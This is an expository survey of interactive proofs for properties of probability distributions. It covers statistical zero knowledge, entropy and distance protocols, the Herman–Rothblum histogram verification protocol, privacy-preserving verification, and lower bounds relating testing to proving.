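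In the game with two graphs, for example, if the graphs differ only in the names of their vertices, a shuffled graph contains no information about the verifier's coin, yet the simulated answer always matches it. The answer has therefore already given the coin's value when the simulated verifier reveals it at the end, which leaves a shortfall of one bit per round.

If no prover can convince the real verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/10, the shortfall is at least log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Goldreich and Vadhan build one circuit from simulated conversations that stop after each verifier message. They build a second from conversations that stop just before each verifier message, and add ℓ − 2 random bits to its output. The first circuit's output has nearly 2 bits more entropy than the second's if the claim is true, and at least 1.3 bits less if it is false.

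Swapping the two circuits in an instance of Entropy Difference turns a yes instance into a no instance and vice versa. Since every problem in SZK reduces to Entropy Difference, SZK is closed under complement, meaning that the complement of every problem in SZK also has a statistical zero-knowledge proof. Okamoto had already proved this, and also that public coins are enough for every problem in SZK. But Goldreich and Vadhan report that very few researchers fully understood his proof of the public-coin result.

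Public coins matter because they allow a general conversion that protects the prover's secrets from dishonest verifiers as well as honest ones.

### From distance to entropy and back

To prove that two circuits C₀ and C₁ are close, the parties restate the question in terms of entropy. Let b be a fair coin and y a sample from C_b. The further apart the circuits' distributions are, the easier it is to guess b from y, and the lower the entropy of b given y. A bound of Vadhan's, which Berman and colleagues use, shows that this entropy is at most 0.650 bits if the distance is at least 2/3, and at least 0.667 bits if the distance is at most 1/3.

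The parties build two new circuits. The first outputs y and a fresh biased coin with an entropy of 0.658 bits, which comes up heads about 17% of the time. The second outputs y and b. The first new circuit has at least 0.008 bits more entropy than the second if C₀ and C₁ are far apart, and at least 0.008 bits less if they are close. With 121 independent copies of each, the difference exceeds one bit. To show that C₀ and C₁ are close, the prover swaps the new circuits and uses the entropy protocol. If C₁ outputs n random bits, this proves that C₀ is close to uniform.

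The parties can also convert Entropy Difference back into Statistical Difference by building two new circuits. Both circuits run X on a random input r to get x, and pick a random hash function h with 100-bit values. The first circuit also draws a sample y from Y, then outputs x, h and the hash value of (r, y). The second outputs x, h and 100 random bits.

In the flat example, X has an entropy of 60 bits, so 2^40 inputs lead to each x. Y has 2^40 outcomes, so each x has 2^80 possible pairs (r, y). Their hash values cover at most a millionth of the 2^100 possible values, so the new circuits are almost as far apart as possible. If the entropies are reversed, each x has 2^120 equally likely pairs, so the hash value is nearly uniform and the distance between the new circuits is below 0.001.

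The parties combine these steps to reverse Statistical Difference. They convert a pair of circuits into an entropy comparison, swap the two sides, and convert the result back. This turns close pairs into far ones and vice versa, so the prover can show that the original pair is close by playing the guessing game on the reversed pair.

Entropy can also be used to avoid the condition on the squared distance, but a single comparison isn't enough. A sample from the coins leaves 0.81 bits of entropy in b, and a sample from the circuits with names leaves only 0.70, so entropy ranks the two pairs in the wrong order too. *On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover* (Hu and Liu, 2026) combines many comparisons. Mixing the two circuits shrinks every imbalance θ by a chosen factor. For each factor, the entropy left in b gives the average of a different smooth function of θ. A weighted sum of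 these functions can approximate |θ| as closely as desired, and the average of |θ| is the distance.

Some of the weights are negative. For these, Hu and Liu swap the corresponding parts of two larger circuits, so that the difference in entropy between the larger circuits equals the whole sum, up to a scaling factor. This puts Statistical Difference in SZK for any two constant distances, such as 0.5 and 0.3, which answers the first open question in Sahai and Vadhan's paper.

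The weights grow exponentially as the gap between the distances shrinks, so the method requires a gap of at least about 1/log n. Hu and Liu prove that no other choice of weights in their construction would do much better. The question remains open for gaps that shrink like 1/n. Their method also works for quantum circuits. Liu (2023) had already extended the work of Berman and colleagues to quantum circuits in *Quantum state testing beyond the polarizing regime and quantum triangular discrimination*.

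### Checking a stated distance

If zero knowledge isn't necessary, a protocol can handle small gaps. Berman and colleagues give a constant-round protocol in which the prover states the distance between two circuits' output distributions and the verifier checks it to within any margin δ, in time polynomial in 1/δ. The verifier catches a prover who overstates or understates the distance by more than this margin.

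The verifier draws many outcomes, each from a randomly chosen circuit, and sends them to the prover. The prover states the imbalance of each outcome, and the verifier averages the absolute values of these imbalances. The hard part is making sure that the stated imbalances are correct.

If an outcome has a true imbalance of 0.5, three quarters of the inputs that lead to it belong to C₁. Nearly all lists of 100 such inputs then contain about 75 from C₁. If the prover instead claims an imbalance of 0.9, it must show that nearly all the lists contain about 95. Fewer than one list in 2,900 contains 95 or more, so the lower-bound protocol detects the false claim.

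To use that protocol, the verifier needs to know the total number of lists, which depends on the unknown number of inputs behind each outcome. Over many outcomes, the product of these numbers is predictable because the average of their logarithms is close to m + 1 minus the entropy of a random outcome. The prover can establish that entropy in a separate proof.

### What samples alone cannot do

The proofs of closeness and of low entropy all use the circuits' inputs. In the entropy protocol, the prover names inputs for the verifier to check, and the conversion back to Statistical Difference hashes the random bits r that produced a sample. A customer who buys data gets the samples without those bits.

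In November 2026, Canonne and colleagues proved that this limitation is unavoidable. Any method that converts Entropy Difference into Statistical Difference using only samples needs on the order of 2^(n/2) of them. They showed that a method needing fewer would make it possible to reverse Statistical Difference with few samples, which the √N bound for verifying uniformity rules out.

1. Suppose a method exists that uses t samples from the original distributions for each sample from the new ones.
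2. The conversion from distance to entropy also works with samples, because it only requires coin flips and a constant number of draws. Swapping the two sides costs nothing.
3. The three steps together reverse Statistical Difference, using on the order of t samples.
4. Apply the reversal to an unknown distribution D and the uniform distribution. The new pair is far apart if D is uniform and close if D is far from uniform.
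5. A constant number of rounds of the guessing game would therefore verify that D is uniform. Since this takes on the order of √N = 2^(n/2) samples, t must be at least that large.

The reversal only covers distances of at least 2/3, but Herman and Rothblum state the √N bound for distributions that are uniform on half the outcomes, which are at distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution. Distributions that are uniform on a random quarter of the outcomes are at distance 3/4, which the reversal does cover. They produce collisions only four times as often as the uniform distribution, so detecting them still takes on the order of √N samples.

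More computing power doesn't help, because the bound is only on the number of samples. Given the circuits, the number of runs needed is polynomial in m and n.

However, being able to run a circuit on chosen inputs doesn't make every such conversion possible. Berman and colleagues cite a result by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang that no efficient method can reverse the entropy of a single circuit if it can only run the circuit and not examine how it works. Reversing entropy means turning circuits with entropy above some threshold into circuits with entropy below another, and vice versa. Entropy Difference avoids this problem because it compares two circuits, which the parties can swap.

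Canonne and colleagues ask how much access to the distributions is enough for Statistical Difference to remain complete for SZK. Running the circuits is enough, and their result suggests that samples alone are not. An intermediate option is to give the verifier the probability D(x) with each sample x. Without a prover, the verifier could then estimate the entropy as the average of log₂(1/D(x)), and the distance from uniform as the average of 1 − 1/(N·D(x)) with negative values counted as zero. This would make uniformity easy to verify, so the proof of the 2^(n/2) bound would no longer apply. Whether Statistical Difference remains complete with this kind of access is an open question.

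## The claim that a distribution has a stated entropy or support size

A verifier that knew the probability of each of its samples could easily estimate the entropy of D. A customer who buys purchase records doesn't get these probabilities, but the company that sells the records can state them. In the protocols of Herman and Rothblum, the prover states a probability for every outcome that the verifier sends, and the verifier tests these statements against its own samples.

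Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that, with a prover's help, about √N samples are enough to verify a stated entropy, support size or distance from uniform. Without a prover, it takes about N/log N samples.

The simulation argument for uniformity rules out using far fewer samples. It concerns distinguishing the uniform distribution from one that is uniform on an unknown half of the outcomes. The two differ by one bit in entropy, by N/2 in support size and by 1/2 in distance from uniform, so the bound covers claims about all three quantities.

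### From probabilities to a histogram

All three quantities can be computed from the histogram of D, and approximate probabilities are enough. Herman and Rothblum's 2023 protocol sorts the outcomes into buckets, where bucket j contains those with probabilities between e^(jτ)/N and e^((j+1)τ)/N, and τ is a small accuracy parameter. With τ = 0.01, the probabilities within a bucket differ by at most about 1%. For N = 2^20, this gives about 2,300 buckets if a single bucket holds all outcomes less likely than τ²/N.

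If bucket j has a total probability of p_j, it contains about N·p_j·e^(−jτ) outcomes. This gives all three quantities:

- The entropy is about the sum of p_j·log₂(N·e^(−jτ)).
- The support size is about the sum of N·p_j·e^(−jτ).
- The distance from uniform is about the sum of p_j·(1 − e^(−jτ)) over the buckets with j above zero.

For other label-invariant properties, the prover also sends the histogram of a distribution that has the property and is close to D. The verifier checks that the two histograms are close and that the second one fits the property. The second check requires a fast way to decide whether a histogram fits the property, and most natural properties have one.

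### The protocol

Let s be a number of samples somewhat larger than √N.

1. The verifier flips 2s coins. For each heads it draws a sample from D, and for each tails it picks one of the N outcomes uniformly at random. It sends all 2s outcomes to the prover and keeps the coins secret.
2. The prover tags each outcome with the number of its bucket, or with "impossible" if D never produces it.
3. The verifier rejects if a sample from D has the tag "impossible", or if the same outcome has two different tags. Otherwise it computes v_j, the share of the samples from D that have tag j.
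4. The verifier tests the bucket sizes. If the tags are correct, bucket j contains a share of about v_j·e^(−jτ) of all N outcomes, so about this share of the uniform draws should have tag j.
5. The verifier draws s fresh samples from D and counts how often they hit the earlier samples with tag j. There are about s·v_j of these, each with a claimed probability of about e^(jτ)/N, so it expects about s²·v_j·e^(jτ)/N hits.

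The verifier rejects if either count is too far off for any bucket with a significant share of the samples. Otherwise, the shares v_j form the histogram. The prover sends only one message, and the verifier carries out both tests alone.

### Why only honest tags pass both tests

For each sample from D with tag j, let R be N times its true probability, so R = 1 for every outcome of the uniform distribution. The tag represents the claim that R is about r = e^(jτ).

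The fresh samples hit an outcome about s·R/N times. Step 5 therefore tests whether the average of R over these samples is r.

Step 4 tests whether the average of 1/R is 1/r. An outcome with probability R/N is R times as likely to come from D as from a uniform draw. The prover doesn't know the coins, so it can't treat samples from D and uniform draws differently. If it gives tag j to some outcomes with R = 2, it tags about one uniform draw for every two samples from D. Among outcomes with tag j, the ratio of uniform draws to samples from D is therefore about the average of 1/R.

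By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/R is at least 1 divided by the average of R, with equality only if R is constant. If both tests hold exactly, these two quantities are equal, so R must be r for every sample with tag j. The same argument applies to every tag, so only correct tags can pass both tests exactly.

### One distribution and two false claims

Suppose half the probability is spread evenly over N/4 outcomes and half is spread evenly over the other 3N/4. R is 2 for the first group and 2/3 for the second, and a sample is equally likely to come from either. The average of R is therefore 4/3, and the average of 1/R is 1. The distribution is at distance 1/4 from uniform, and its entropy is 0.21 bits below the maximum.

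If the prover claims that D is uniform, it gives every outcome the tag 0. The verifier finds nothing wrong in step 4, because all uniform draws should have this tag. But two samples from D are equal with probability 4/(3N) instead of 1/N. With s = 20√N, or 21 million samples for N = 2^40, the verifier expects 400 hits in step 5 and gets about 533, which is more than six standard deviations too many.

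The prover could instead claim that D is uniform on 3N/4 outcomes, which would give the observed collision probability of 4/(3N). This claim passes step 5 but fails step 4, because it implies that only three quarters of the uniform draws should fall on possible outcomes, and all of them do. To hide this, the prover would have to tag a quarter of the uniform draws, more than five million, as impossible. It would be safest to tag only draws of the less likely outcomes, but two in five of those it receives are samples from D. With even ten such tags, the chance of avoiding every sample from D is only 0.6%.

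A claim between these two fails both tests. At best, the averages of R and 1/R are each about 15% too high.

### How precise the tests must be

Smaller lies are much harder to detect. Suppose half of the samples with a tag are 10% more likely than claimed and the other half are 10% less likely. The average of R is correct, and the average of 1/R is only 1% too high. In general, an error of σ in the tags changes the averages by about σ². Herman and Rothblum therefore set τ to at most σ²/500. Measuring the number of hits to within 1% takes about 10,000 hits, which requires about 100√N samples, and the constants in the full proof are larger.

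Verifying entropy seems to require even more precision, because moving a share σ of the probability can change the entropy by about σ·log₂ N bits. To verify entropy to within ρ, Herman and Rothblum ask for a histogram with error at most about ρ/log N.

Jensen's inequality directly bounds the error in the entropy, apart from the small buckets that the tests skip. The stated entropy exceeds the true entropy by the average of log₂(R/r), which is at most log₂ of the average of R/r. Step 5 limits that average. If Step 5 allows 20% too many hits, the prover can overstate the entropy by at most log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits. Step 4 limits understatements in the same way.

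A company that exaggerates its entropy therefore produces too many hits. Suppose its records are evenly distributed over 2^17 types, but it claims 18 bits and says that every type has probability 2^−18. The customer sends 2,000 of the 4,000 records to the company and keeps the rest as the fresh sample. A true claim would lead to about 15 hits, but this one leads to about 31. If the customer rejects the claim when there are more than 22 hits, each kind of error has a probability below 10%. Estimating the entropy without the company's help would take on the order of 76,000 records. If the company uses many different tags, the customer must test each one separately, which takes more records.

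### Very likely and very unlikely outcomes

Step 4 works only if the prover is unsure which outcomes are samples from D. If an outcome has probability above 1/√N, fewer than one in √N of its copies come from uniform draws. The prover could mistag about √N copies of such outcomes without mistagging any uniform draws, so step 4 would not detect the lie.

The verifier can handle these outcomes without the prover. It draws about √N/τ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and lists every outcome that occurs. The list almost certainly includes every outcome with probability at least τ/√N. Since the list is short, the verifier can learn the probabilities of the listed outcomes from about √N more samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. It then runs the protocol on the remaining outcomes, discarding any sample that is on the list. If the listed or the remaining outcomes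 have a total probability of less than about σ/9, the verifier can ignore them.

Very unlikely outcomes cause the opposite problem. When R is far below 1, nearly all copies of an outcome come from uniform draws, so the prover can call the outcome impossible with little risk of being caught. Such a lie hardly affects the entropy or the distance from uniform, because outcomes with probabilities below τ²/N have a combined probability of at most τ². But these outcomes could make up most of the support, so the protocol for support size assumes that every possible outcome has probability at least 1/N.

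The company's data may not meet this condition. A type with a single record has a probability of one in four billion, far below 1/2^20. The parties could set N to four billion to meet the condition, but the protocol verifies the support size only to within ρN, which would be 40 million types with ρ = 0.01. The company has only about a million types. A margin of 100,000 types would require ρ = 0.000025, and the resources the protocol needs grow polynomially in 1/ρ.

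### Making the honest prover fast

The 2022 protocol already counted hits, but it used an entropy bound in place of the uniform draws. In the example, a prover who claims a support of 3N/4 passes the hit test, but the true entropy is 0.21 bits higher than log₂(3N/4), the entropy that the claim implies. In general, if the hits are correct but D is at distance σ from every distribution that is uniform on the claimed number of outcomes, the entropy of D exceeds the implied value by at least about σ²/32. The verifier can therefore detect the false claim by asking the prover to prove an upper bound on the entropy. Herman and Rothblum used a protocol from statistical zero knowledge for this proof.

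That protocol treats a list of k ≈ (log N)/σ² samples as a single outcome. The honest prover has to search through on the order of N^k possibilities, which takes more than polynomial time in N.

In the 2023 protocol, the honest prover only has to look up probabilities. If it doesn't know them, it can estimate them from about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy, but far fewer samples are not enough. The estimates may put an outcome near the edge of one bucket into the neighbouring bucket, but the tests tolerate this.

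The number of samples the prover draws can be enormous when high accuracy is required. The prover's algorithm in the proof draws 300·N·log N/τ³ samples. For σ = 0.1 and τ = σ²/500, that is more than 10^17 samples for every outcome in the domain. A company that holds the complete collection does not need to draw these samples, because it can count the records of each type in a single pass.

### Verification with public coins

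The 2023 protocol depends on secret coins, and half of the outcomes in the verifier's message are samples from D. Herman's 2024 public-coin protocol needs no secret coins and doesn't send the prover any samples. The verifier picks s outcomes uniformly at random and sends them to the prover, which states the probability of each. The verifier draws two batches of s samples from D only after it receives these probabilities.

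The verifier again groups the outcomes by their stated probabilities and makes two counts for each group:

- It counts hits in the first batch, which tests whether the average of R is r.
- It counts triple collisions, in which an outcome from the group occurs in both batches. This tests whether the average of R² is r².

The variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. If both counts are as expected, the variance is close to zero, and by Chebyshev's inequality nearly all stated probabilities are close to the true ones.

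The averages here are over uniform draws instead of samples from D. In the earlier example, R is 2 for a quarter of these draws and 2/3 for the rest, so its average is 1, and a claim that D is uniform passes the first test. The claim fails the second test because the average of R² is 4/3 instead of 1.

Triple collisions are much rarer than ordinary hits. If most probabilities are close to 1/N, there are about s³/N² triple collisions, so the verifier starts to see them only when s is around N^(2/3). For N = 2^40, s is then about 107 million. In the private-coin protocol, each tagged sample from D has already occurred once, so one more hit provides similar information. There are about s²/N such hits, and they appear when s is around √N.

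The table compares the protocols for label-invariant properties, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy.

| Protocol | Coins | Verifier's samples | Communication | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of D | public | √N | N | N |
| 2022 protocol | private | √N | √N | N^(log N) |
| 2023 protocol | private | √N | √N | N |
| 2024 protocol | public | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) | N |

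Chiesa and Gur's lower bound for entropy and distance from uniform requires the number of samples times the communication to be at least about N. This product is N^(4/3) in Herman's protocol. The lower bound does not rule out a public-coin protocol with √N samples and √N communication, and the block protocol nearly achieves this for support size. It is not known whether every label-invariant property has such a protocol.

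Herman's protocol can also verify how far D is from any distribution Q that the verifier knows, even though this distance isn't label-invariant. The verifier averages ½·N·|D(x) − Q(x)| over its uniform draws x, using the stated probabilities for D(x).

### Keeping the samples from the prover

A hospital checking a claim about patient data may not want to show the records to the prover. Du and colleagues measure differential privacy with two numbers, ε and δ. Adding or removing one sample can change the probability of any set of conversations by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, so smaller values of ε give stronger privacy.

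The 2023 protocol gives the verifier's samples almost no privacy. If the verifier uses a sample x for one position in its message, it sends x there with probability just over 1/2 and each of the other N − 1 outcomes with probability 1/(2N). Seeing x in that position is therefore N + 1 times as likely if the sample is x as if it is something else. For N = 2^40, this ratio is about a trillion, which corresponds to a privacy parameter ε of about 28.

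In protocols with one message and one reply, private coins lose their advantage when ε is at most on the order of 1/√s and δ is at most on the order of 1/s^(5/2). Du and colleagues convert any such protocol into a public-coin protocol as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random seed, which assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every message it could have sent in the original protocol.
2. The prover looks for a message whose number is at most six times the message's average probability over samples from D. It sends this message together with its reply.
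3. The verifier draws its samples and calculates how likely it would have been to send that message and then accept the reply. The more likely this is, and the smaller the message's random number, the more likely the verifier is to accept.

The privacy condition usually keeps the average probabilities in step 2 close to those the verifier calculates in step 3. The random numbers stop a dishonest prover from searching for a rare message that would let a false claim pass. Random hash values play a similar role in the lower-bound protocol for set sizes.

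If the original protocol errs with probability at most 0.1%, the new one accepts true claims at least 73.3% of the time and false ones at most 9.5% of the time. The conversion raises ε to 4ε and δ to about 377δ, and the verifier may take impractically long to run.

The limit on ε is much looser if the verifier randomizes each sample separately before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. Private coins then lose their advantage once ε is on the order of 1/√(log s). For a million samples, ignoring constants, one sample can then change the probabilities by about 30%, compared with 0.1% under the first condition. The verifier can shuffle the randomized samples, which hides where each one came from and makes the whole message much more private.

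Private coins do help when ε is on the order of log s. The 2023 protocol's message meets this very weak standard, and the protocol needs only about √N samples, whereas the best known public-coin protocol needs N^(2/3).

### The price of privacy

In a public-coin protocol, the verifier has to protect only its verdict. Du and colleagues show that it can do this without extra communication by drawing ⌈6/ε⌉ times as many samples, which is 600 times as many for ε = 0.01.

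For label-invariant properties, adding random noise to the counts in Herman's protocol reduces the required number of samples to about (N/ε)^(2/3). For ε = 0.01, privacy multiplies the number of samples by about 22, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. One additional sample can create many triple collisions if it matches an outcome that occurs often in the other batch, so the verifier first runs a private test to check that no outcome is too frequent.

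This protocol doesn't help at the privacy level where private coins lose their advantage. If ε is 1/√s, the formula gives s = N, about the number of samples needed to learn the distribution without privacy.

Du and colleagues also give a private protocol for verifying the claim that several attributes, such as product and age, are independent. The prover sends the distribution of each attribute. These define a distribution in which the attributes are independent, and the verifier tests whether its samples from D fit that distribution. If D is at least σ from every distribution with independent attributes, it is at least σ from this one, whatever the prover sent.

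With N possible combinations, the verifier needs on the order of √N/(σ√ε) + √N/σ² samples, which is provably close to optimal. For N = 2^20, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the two terms are about 32,000 and 102,000, so privacy raises the total by less than a third, ignoring constants.

The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim about private argument systems. In the withdrawn protocol, the prover committed to a full description of a distribution by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, and later revealed single entries on request. To check the description against its own samples, the verifier had to ask for their stated probabilities, which revealed the samples to the prover. The verifier can look up entries privately if it holds the whole description, but then the prover has to send a very long message.

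An anonymous reviewer found the mistake, which also affected the claim that the independence protocol was computationally efficient. The new version uses a different algorithm to restore that result. Du and colleagues also credit Elena Ghazi with finding an error in an earlier version of the conversion to public coins.

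## The claim that a data analysis was carried out correctly

Entropy and support size are label-invariant, but few findings in data analysis are. An analyst who reports that sales of a product rise with the buyer's age makes a claim about particular record types, and a customer can't confirm it from a histogram that omits the labels. The customer wants to know whether the finding is true without collecting enough data to repeat the analysis.

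The protocols for this problem check whether the analyst's conclusion holds for the distribution D or for one close to it, not how the analyst reached it. How accurate an accepted conclusion must be depends on the kind of claim. If the analyst claims that 30% of buyers are over 60, and the verifier rejects whenever D is at distance 0.05 or more from having this property, an accepted figure is very likely within five percentage points of the truth. An accepted average can be much further off, because a few extreme values can change it a lot. If the average purchase is $50, moving 1% of the probability to purchases of $5,100 raises it to $100.50. D is therefore within distance 0.01 of a distribution whose average is over $100, and the verifier may accept the false claim that D's average is over $100.

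### A proof for named outcomes

Chiesa and Gur's generic protocol can check such findings, but only if the prover sends a full description of D. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) simultaneously brought the verifier's samples, communication and running time below N for a large class of properties that depend on names.

A property belongs to the class if a shallow circuit, given the complete list of probabilities, can tell distributions close to the property from those far from it. A shallow circuit has no long chains in which each gate needs the previous gate's output. A program that uses little memory can replace the circuit.

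Known methods for checking a circuit's result work on strings. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier checks that a long string is close to one the circuit accepts, while reading only a small part of it. By the end of the interaction, the string is divided into blocks, with a claim about the bits in each. If the string is far from every acceptable one, a fixed share of these claims are false, so the verifier only has to look up a few random blocks. A customer who has only samples from the distribution can't look up blocks in this way.

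Herman and Rothblum first solve this for a distribution that is uniform over an unknown set of known size. The string has one bit for each outcome, and the bit is 1 if the outcome is in the set. The verifier knows only that the bits of its own samples are 1.

1. The verifier picks a random reordering of the bits and sends it to the prover, so that the possible outcomes are spread over all the blocks.
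2. The parties run the proof of proximity, which produces a claim about each block.
3. The verifier picks some blocks at random and others because they contain one of its samples. It sends the prover a single list, without revealing why it chose each block.
4. The prover sends all the bits in these blocks.
5. The verifier rejects if a block doesn't fit the claim about it, if the random blocks contain too many 1s, or if the bit of one of its samples is 0.

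If the finding is false, the prover has to change bits in many blocks to make them fit. Changing only 0s to 1s would produce too many 1s, so the prover must also change many 1s to 0s. Each change from 1 to 0 marks a possible outcome as impossible, and the prover doesn't know which outcomes the verifier has drawn. This version takes about N^(1/3) samples and N^(2/3) bits of communication. For N = 2^40, that is about 10,000 samples and 13 megabytes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

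When outcomes have different probabilities, the string becomes a table in which each outcome has a number of 1s proportional to its probability, at places chosen by a hash function. The verifier doesn't know how many places a sample fills, so it guesses the sample's probability and uses that guess to pick a place. After the prover has sent the bits, the verifier reveals its samples and asks for their probabilities, which it checks with Herman and Rothblum's histogram protocol. It then knows which guesses were accurate enough that the bit should be 1.

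Because this last check has to detect very small lies about the probabilities, the verifier needs about N^(18/19) samples and N^(37/38) bits of communication, plus a number of bits that grows with the circuit's depth. For N = 2^40, N^(18/19) is about 256 billion. By comparison, *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* cites a test of whether a distribution over bit strings is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never makes a string less likely. That test needs about N/log N samples, or 40 billion for the same N, and no prover. N^(18/19) falls below N/log N only when N exceeds about 2^122, so the protocol has theoretical rather than practical value. A histogram protocol that matched the best known lower bound would reduce the exponents to 5/6 and 11/12, and the number of samples for N = 2^40 to about 11 billion.

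### Committing to a whole distribution

The argument system in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* again uses the full description, but the prover doesn't send all of it. Instead, the prover sends a short string, the digest, that commits it to the description, and later reveals only the entries the verifier asks for. This requires a collision-resistant hash function, which is one where it is hard to find two different inputs with the same output.

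Suppose there are four outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prover writes these numbers at the leaves of a tree. Above each pair of leaves, it writes a label containing their total probability (0.7 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second) and the hash of the two leaves. The label at the top, which is the digest, contains the total, 1, and the hash of the two labels below it.

To reveal the probability of the third outcome, the prover sends 0.2, the neighbouring 0.1 and the two middle labels. The verifier checks that 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, that 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and that the hashes match. If the prover changed 0.2 to another number, the hashes would no longer produce the digest that the verifier already has. The totals also prevent the prover from stating probabilities that add up to more than 1.

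The reply also shows that the first three outcomes have a total probability of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Such running totals let the verifier draw samples from the description. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 and asks for the first outcome at which the running total reaches that number. If the number is 0.75, the sample is the third outcome.

The whole protocol takes four messages and combines these steps:

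1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover builds the tree for its description D′ and sends the digest.
3. The verifier draws about √N samples from D and asks the prover to reveal their probabilities under D′. It also draws samples from D′. This is all it needs to test whether D′ is close to D.
4. The parties treat D′ as a long sorted string in which each outcome appears a number of times proportional to its probability. The verifier can look up any position in this string by asking for the outcome at the corresponding running total.
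5. They check that the string is close to one that the analyst's program accepts. For this they use an interactive argument of proximity, the argument-system version of a proof of proximity.

The program can be any polynomial-time algorithm that decides the property from a full description of the distribution, however deep its circuit is. If the property is in NP, the prover also needs a certificate. For example, secret keys could serve as the certificate for a claim about encrypted data.

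If each hash takes 32 bytes and each probability 8 bytes, revealing one of N = 2^40 outcomes takes about 3.2 kilobytes. Revealing √N outcomes takes about 3.4 gigabytes, while the full description takes more than five terabytes. The honest prover needs about N samples and polynomial time. For label-invariant properties, the verifier can skip step 5 by drawing samples from D′ with their probabilities and building the histogram itself. The prover's running time is then also about N for most properties of interest.

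If someone learns to find collisions, the digest no longer ties the prover to one description. Suppose D is uniform on half the domain, and the prover claims that it is uniform on all of it. The verifier would normally notice that too many of its samples repeat. But a prover that can reveal the same entry in two ways can wait to see which samples repeat, state probabilities high enough to explain the repeats, and answer all other questions as if D′ were uniform. The verifier can then no longer rely on its verdict. An honest prover would still convince it, and collisions found after the conversation wouldn't undermine the verdict, because a cheating prover needs them during the conversation.

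The √N lower bound for uniformity still holds with a secure hash function, but not when the verifier has stronger access to the distribution. Biswas and colleagues point out that pairwise conditional access lets a verifier check a full description with about √(log N) queries.

### From a positive test to a proof

In all these protocols, the honest prover needs about N samples, enough to learn the whole distribution. A company that holds the complete data set already has them, but an analyst often works from a much smaller sample. Suppose a survey firm says it picks every household on a confidential list with equal probability. Testing this claim, that D is uniform over an unknown set of outcomes, takes about N^(2/3) samples, or about 107 million for N = 2^40. An analyst who has run this test would like to prove the result to a customer who has fewer samples.

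*Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that the analyst can't do this with the same sample. In every protocol for this claim, either the verifier draws about N^(2/3) samples, which is enough to run the test without the prover, or the honest prover draws on the order of N samples, which is about a trillion here.

The proof turns any protocol whose honest prover uses fewer samples into a test without a prover. The first step is to simplify the protocol so that the honest prover sends all its samples to the verifier in one message, and the verifier uses them to work out the rest of the conversation alone. The message may be long and the verifier slow, but neither party needs more samples than before. A dishonest prover gains nothing by sending false samples, because simulating the conversation with them amounts to a strategy that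 the original protocol already had to withstand.

Now suppose that a tester without a prover wants to know whether D, a distribution over N outcomes, is uniform on half of them. The tester uses a protocol for 2N outcomes and invents the prover's message:

1. It adds N new outcomes and chooses N/2 of them as a known set. It then defines a larger distribution Q. To sample from Q, it flips a coin and draws from D on heads and from the known set on tails.
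2. It draws as many samples as the honest prover would from some distribution that is uniform on N outcomes. It keeps only the pattern of repeats and fills it with random members of the known set. This is the invented message.
3. It draws the verifier's samples from Q.
4. It renames all 2N outcomes at random, in the message and in the verifier's samples, and applies the verifier's decision rule.

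If D is uniform on N/2 outcomes, then Q is uniform on N outcomes, and the random names hide which of these belong to the known set. The invented message has the right pattern of repeats, and each outcome in it is as likely to appear among the verifier's samples as it would be in a real conversation. The decision rule therefore accepts with high probability. If D is far from uniform on half the outcomes, Q is at least half as far from the property. The invented message is then one possible lie, so the rule rejects it with high probability.

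The tester invents the message without drawing from D, so it needs no more samples than the protocol's verifier. Any such test takes about N^(2/3) samples, so the verifier does too. The construction fails only if the message has to contain more distinct outcomes than the known set does, which requires the honest prover to draw more than a quarter as many samples as the protocol has outcomes. With that many samples, the prover can list possible outcomes that the verifier couldn't have invented.

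The bound applies to any number of rounds, to private coins and to argument systems. It leaves almost no room to trade the verifier's samples against the prover's, because a verifier with far fewer than N^(2/3) samples needs a prover with about N. The histogram protocol uses about √N samples for the verifier and N for the prover, so neither number can fall much further.

### Claims about repeated samples

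The test needs N^(2/3) samples because some distributions that are far from uniform on any set produce as many pairs of equal samples as a uniform one would. Suppose N/2 outcomes have probability 1/N and N/6 have probability 3/N. Two samples are then equal with probability 2/N, the same as for a distribution that is uniform on half the domain. Three samples are all equal with probability 5/N² instead of 4/N², so the tester needs enough samples to see three equal ones, as the verifier does in Herman's public-coin protocol.

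Herman and Rothblum extend the lower bound to the k-collision probability, the chance that k samples are all equal. Its smallest possible value is 1/N^(k−1). To verify that it is at most a certain constant multiple of this minimum, either the verifier must draw about N^(1−1/k) samples, as many as a tester needs, or the honest prover must draw on the order of N. For k = 10 and N = 2^40, a tester needs about 69 billion samples.

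The proof uses pairs of distributions that have the same collision probabilities for fewer than k samples but different ones for k samples. The tester can again invent the prover's message, but it must now replace each outcome with one of equal probability from the known half. This works if no outcome has a probability above a constant multiple of 1/N, because each group of equally likely outcomes then contains enough replacements.

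Testing support size or distance from uniform takes about N/log N samples, but proving a bound on either can take more. If the verifier uses at most N^(1−c) samples for some constant c > 0, the honest prover needs on the order of N, so the analyst must collect more data to prove the answer than to find it. Herman and Rothblum leave open whether a prover with N/log N samples could convince a verifier with N/log² N.

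### When a small sample is enough

An analyst can prove some claims without learning the whole distribution. *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) calls a proof doubly sublinear if the verifier needs fewer samples than it would to test the claim alone, and the honest prover needs fewer than it would to learn the distribution. In the paper's simplest example of a property with such a proof, the outcomes are points with two coordinates in a finite field, and the claim is that every point that can occur lies on the graph of one unknown polynomial of degree d.

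A tester with only d samples learns nothing, because d values of a random polynomial of degree d look completely random. A prover with enough samples can find a polynomial that fits them and send it to the verifier. The verifier then checks that its own samples lie on the polynomial's graph. As with a list of possible outcomes, 44 samples are enough for the verifier to reject with probability 99% if D is at distance 0.1 or more from the property.

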